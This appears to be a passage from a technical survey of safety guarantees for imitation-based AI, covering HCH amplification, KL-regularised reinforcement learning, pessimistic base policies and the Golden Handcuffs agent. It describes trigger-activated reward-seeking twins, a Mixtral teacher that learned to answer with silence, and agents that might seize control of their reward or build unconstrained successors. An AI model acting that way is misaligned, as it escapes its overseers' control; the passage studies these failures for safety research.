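A perfect imitator of the clerk can outdo the clerk only in speed and number of copies. Some researchers doubt that imitation could even match people at open-ended work, because a person who spends months on a hard problem keeps learning. Their test case is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Suppose a network learns to predict how AlphaZero improved at chess from beginner to grandmaster level, a rating of about 2,500, and then extrapolates without further training. These researchers are confident that the network would not reach 3,500, a rating AlphaZero itself could reach by continuing to play.

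Defenders of imitation reply that people learn, so a sufficiently faithful imitator of a person must learn too. They expect future imitators could make the jump in chess if they could play as many games as AlphaZero did. Today's systems do not settle the matter, since both sides agree that these systems do not yet imitate people faithfully enough over long periods. If the sceptics are right, the theorems about imitators remain true, but developers will build the most capable systems in other ways. If developers instead add a separate learning mechanism to an imitator, the guarantee covers only the original imitator.

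### Amplification

An imitator can exceed its demonstrator through amplification, in which many imitated people work together. An imitated researcher could split a hard question into ten parts and pass each to another imitated researcher, who could split it again. If each question is split ten ways, a tree with four levels of helpers below the first researcher contains 11,111 imitated people. The idealised version of such a tree is called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH".

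Small errors add up in such a tree. If each imitation goes wrong with probability 1 in 100,000, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 10.5%. Bounds on probability ratios weaken faster because the ratios multiply. If each imitator makes any given contribution at most 0.1% more likely than the real person would, a particular combination of contributions can become about 67,000 times as likely as it would be with the real people.

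The errors can also build up over rounds of training. In iterated amplification, a new imitator learns to reproduce the combined answer of a person and ten helpers, and copies of it become the helpers in the next round. Let d be the total variation distance between the current imitator and an ideal one with the same number of levels. If each round of training adds an error of at most ε, then

new d ≤ 10 × old d + ε.

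If amplification starts from an imitator of a single person with ε = one in a million, the bound is 1.1% after four rounds. After six rounds it exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Some researchers do not consider this fatal, because they think amplification just makes the imitation last longer and the developer can compensate with a more cautious setting, such as a smaller α. This is right in principle, but a smaller α already has severe drawbacks for one imitator. Realizability also becomes harder to satisfy with each round, because the next imitator has to represent a whole team instead of one person.

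A theorem could avoid the tenfold growth by showing that the team corrects its members' errors faster than it adds new ones. Even then, the ideal tree might not be safe. Christiano thought faithfully imitating HCH was a plausible path to an aligned AI for someone with unlimited computing power, but added that HCH itself is "probably not aligned".

### Rewarding an imitator

Reinforcement learning is the more common way to exceed the demonstrator. Developers of leading language models use it after the model has learned to predict text, so a guarantee about imitation covers only part of the training. The usual safeguard is to limit or penalise KL divergence from the base policy, which is the model before reinforcement learning.

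*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, shows how a limit on KL divergence from the base policy can fail even if that policy is an ideal Bayesian imitator. One problem is that an agent can have a small divergence from the base policy, and the clerk whom the policy imitates can too, while the agent's divergence from the clerk is large. Suppose the base policy promises clients a nonexistent feature 1% of the time and the clerk never does. The clerk's divergence from the base policy is small, and an agent that copies the base policy exactly has zero divergence from it, but that agent's divergence from the clerk is infinite.

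Their main theorem concerns events that have never happened before. If the Bayesian imitator's list contains all programs, then each model of the clerk on it has a twin that behaves identically until some simple event occurs, such as the first e-mail of 2030, and acts to maximize reward from then on. If the twin's program is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Data from before the event can't change this ratio, because the two models make the same predictions until then.

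When the event occurs, the Bayesian imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ). The agent can adopt this behaviour for a one-time divergence of about Δ bits. If Δ is 30, the divergence is about 21 nats (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). If the limit on the agent's total lifetime divergence is larger than this, the agent can imitate the clerk until the event and then switch, however well the clerk behaved.

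More training data hardly helps, because it does not affect the ratio between a model and its twin. Its only effect is that more of the simple events have already happened, so those that have not take longer to describe. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A limit on total variation would be even worse. They show that an agent maximising reward under such a limit makes an action more likely only if that action is optimal for the reward, even when the base policy is the demonstrator's own.

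The theorem describes an idealised predictor, and it matters for safety only if nearly maximal reward leads to bad outcomes. For example, an agent might get the most reward by taking control of the process that assigns it.

### What the language-model experiment adds

In the experiment with Mixtral, the teacher that learned to say nothing to its student followed a similar pattern. Mixtral was also the teacher's base policy. The teacher's KL divergence was limited to either 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation of 256 tokens. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues ran three experiments with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because the teacher had not learned to get much reward.

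The teachers used most of their allowance early, to switch to silence, and maintaining it then took little more. The 20-nat teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which let more responses fit into the conversation. The 10-nat teacher could not reliably keep the student silent. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the untrained teacher above the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time, and the 10-nat teacher above the 20-nat teacher 82% of the time.

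The effect persisted in longer conversations. Doubling the length to 512 tokens while keeping the same limit on total divergence halved the divergence per token. Yet empty replies from the teacher remained about as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Developers who look only at divergence per token could therefore miss a permanent change in behaviour.

With an allowance of 10 nats, a trained policy can always do something that the base policy does only once in about 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the trained teacher was probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's. The experiment supports the claim that reward training can amplify simple, inhuman behaviour that a predictor has not ruled out. It doesn't test whether maximising reward is itself simple,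 because silence would be a simple strategy under any reward.

### A pessimistic base policy and its cost

As a remedy, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose a pessimistic base policy that follows the minimum rule. While the true policy is in the top set, this base policy never gives an action more probability than the clerk does. Lower base probabilities can only increase the agent's measured divergence, so an agent that stays within b nats of the pessimistic base policy also stays within b nats of the clerk.

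The size of the allowance b still matters. Suppose a clerk leaks the client database once in a billion days. An agent that always leaks it, but otherwise behaves as the clerk does on the days the clerk leaks, has a divergence of only 20.7 nats from the clerk. An allowance of 20 nats would let the probability of a leak rise to about 97%. The pessimistic base policy reliably excludes only actions that the clerk would never take.

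The proposal also limits what the agent can do. If the top models disagree strongly, there may be no action that fits within the allowance, and the agent must then refuse to act or ask a person. Staying close to human behaviour could prevent the agent from using superhuman strategies. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues expect the proposal to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but no more.

### Golden Handcuffs

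Ebtekar and Cohen's agent maximises reward directly on most steps. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected future reward falls to −1 or below, and also at random moments that become rarer over time.

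Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or outperforms its best mentor at almost all steps, with the number of exceptions over T steps growing only slightly faster than T^(2/3). They also prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant, the optimising part of the agent is never the first to trigger an event that a program of K bits can recognise. If the mentors never trigger the event either, it never happens. The agent could therefore outperform its mentors at familiar kinds of work, but it could not achieve anything easy to describe that they cannot. They also warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks the handcuffs and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

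The agent is not computable, so any real version would be an approximation. Suwandi calculates how much extra caution this requires when the horizon is finite. Suppose that, under every policy the agent considers, the approximate model's probabilities for whole episodes are off by at most b in total variation. Then raising the deferral threshold by (L + 1)b ensures that the agent defers whenever the ideal agent would. But the threshold starts at −1 and expected reward cannot exceed 1, so raising the threshold by 2 or more makes the agent always defer. With L = 100, this happens once b reaches about 2%. Protecting against an event with K + C = 100 requires an L of about 10³⁰, so b would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰.

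Deferring at the right moments is also not enough for safety. In another of Suwandi's examples, two worlds are equally likely, and the action that succeeds in one fails in the other. An exact agent and an approximate one both expect a decent reward, so neither defers. A tiny error in the approximate agent's model makes it break the tie differently from the exact agent, so it fails in the world where the exact agent succeeds.
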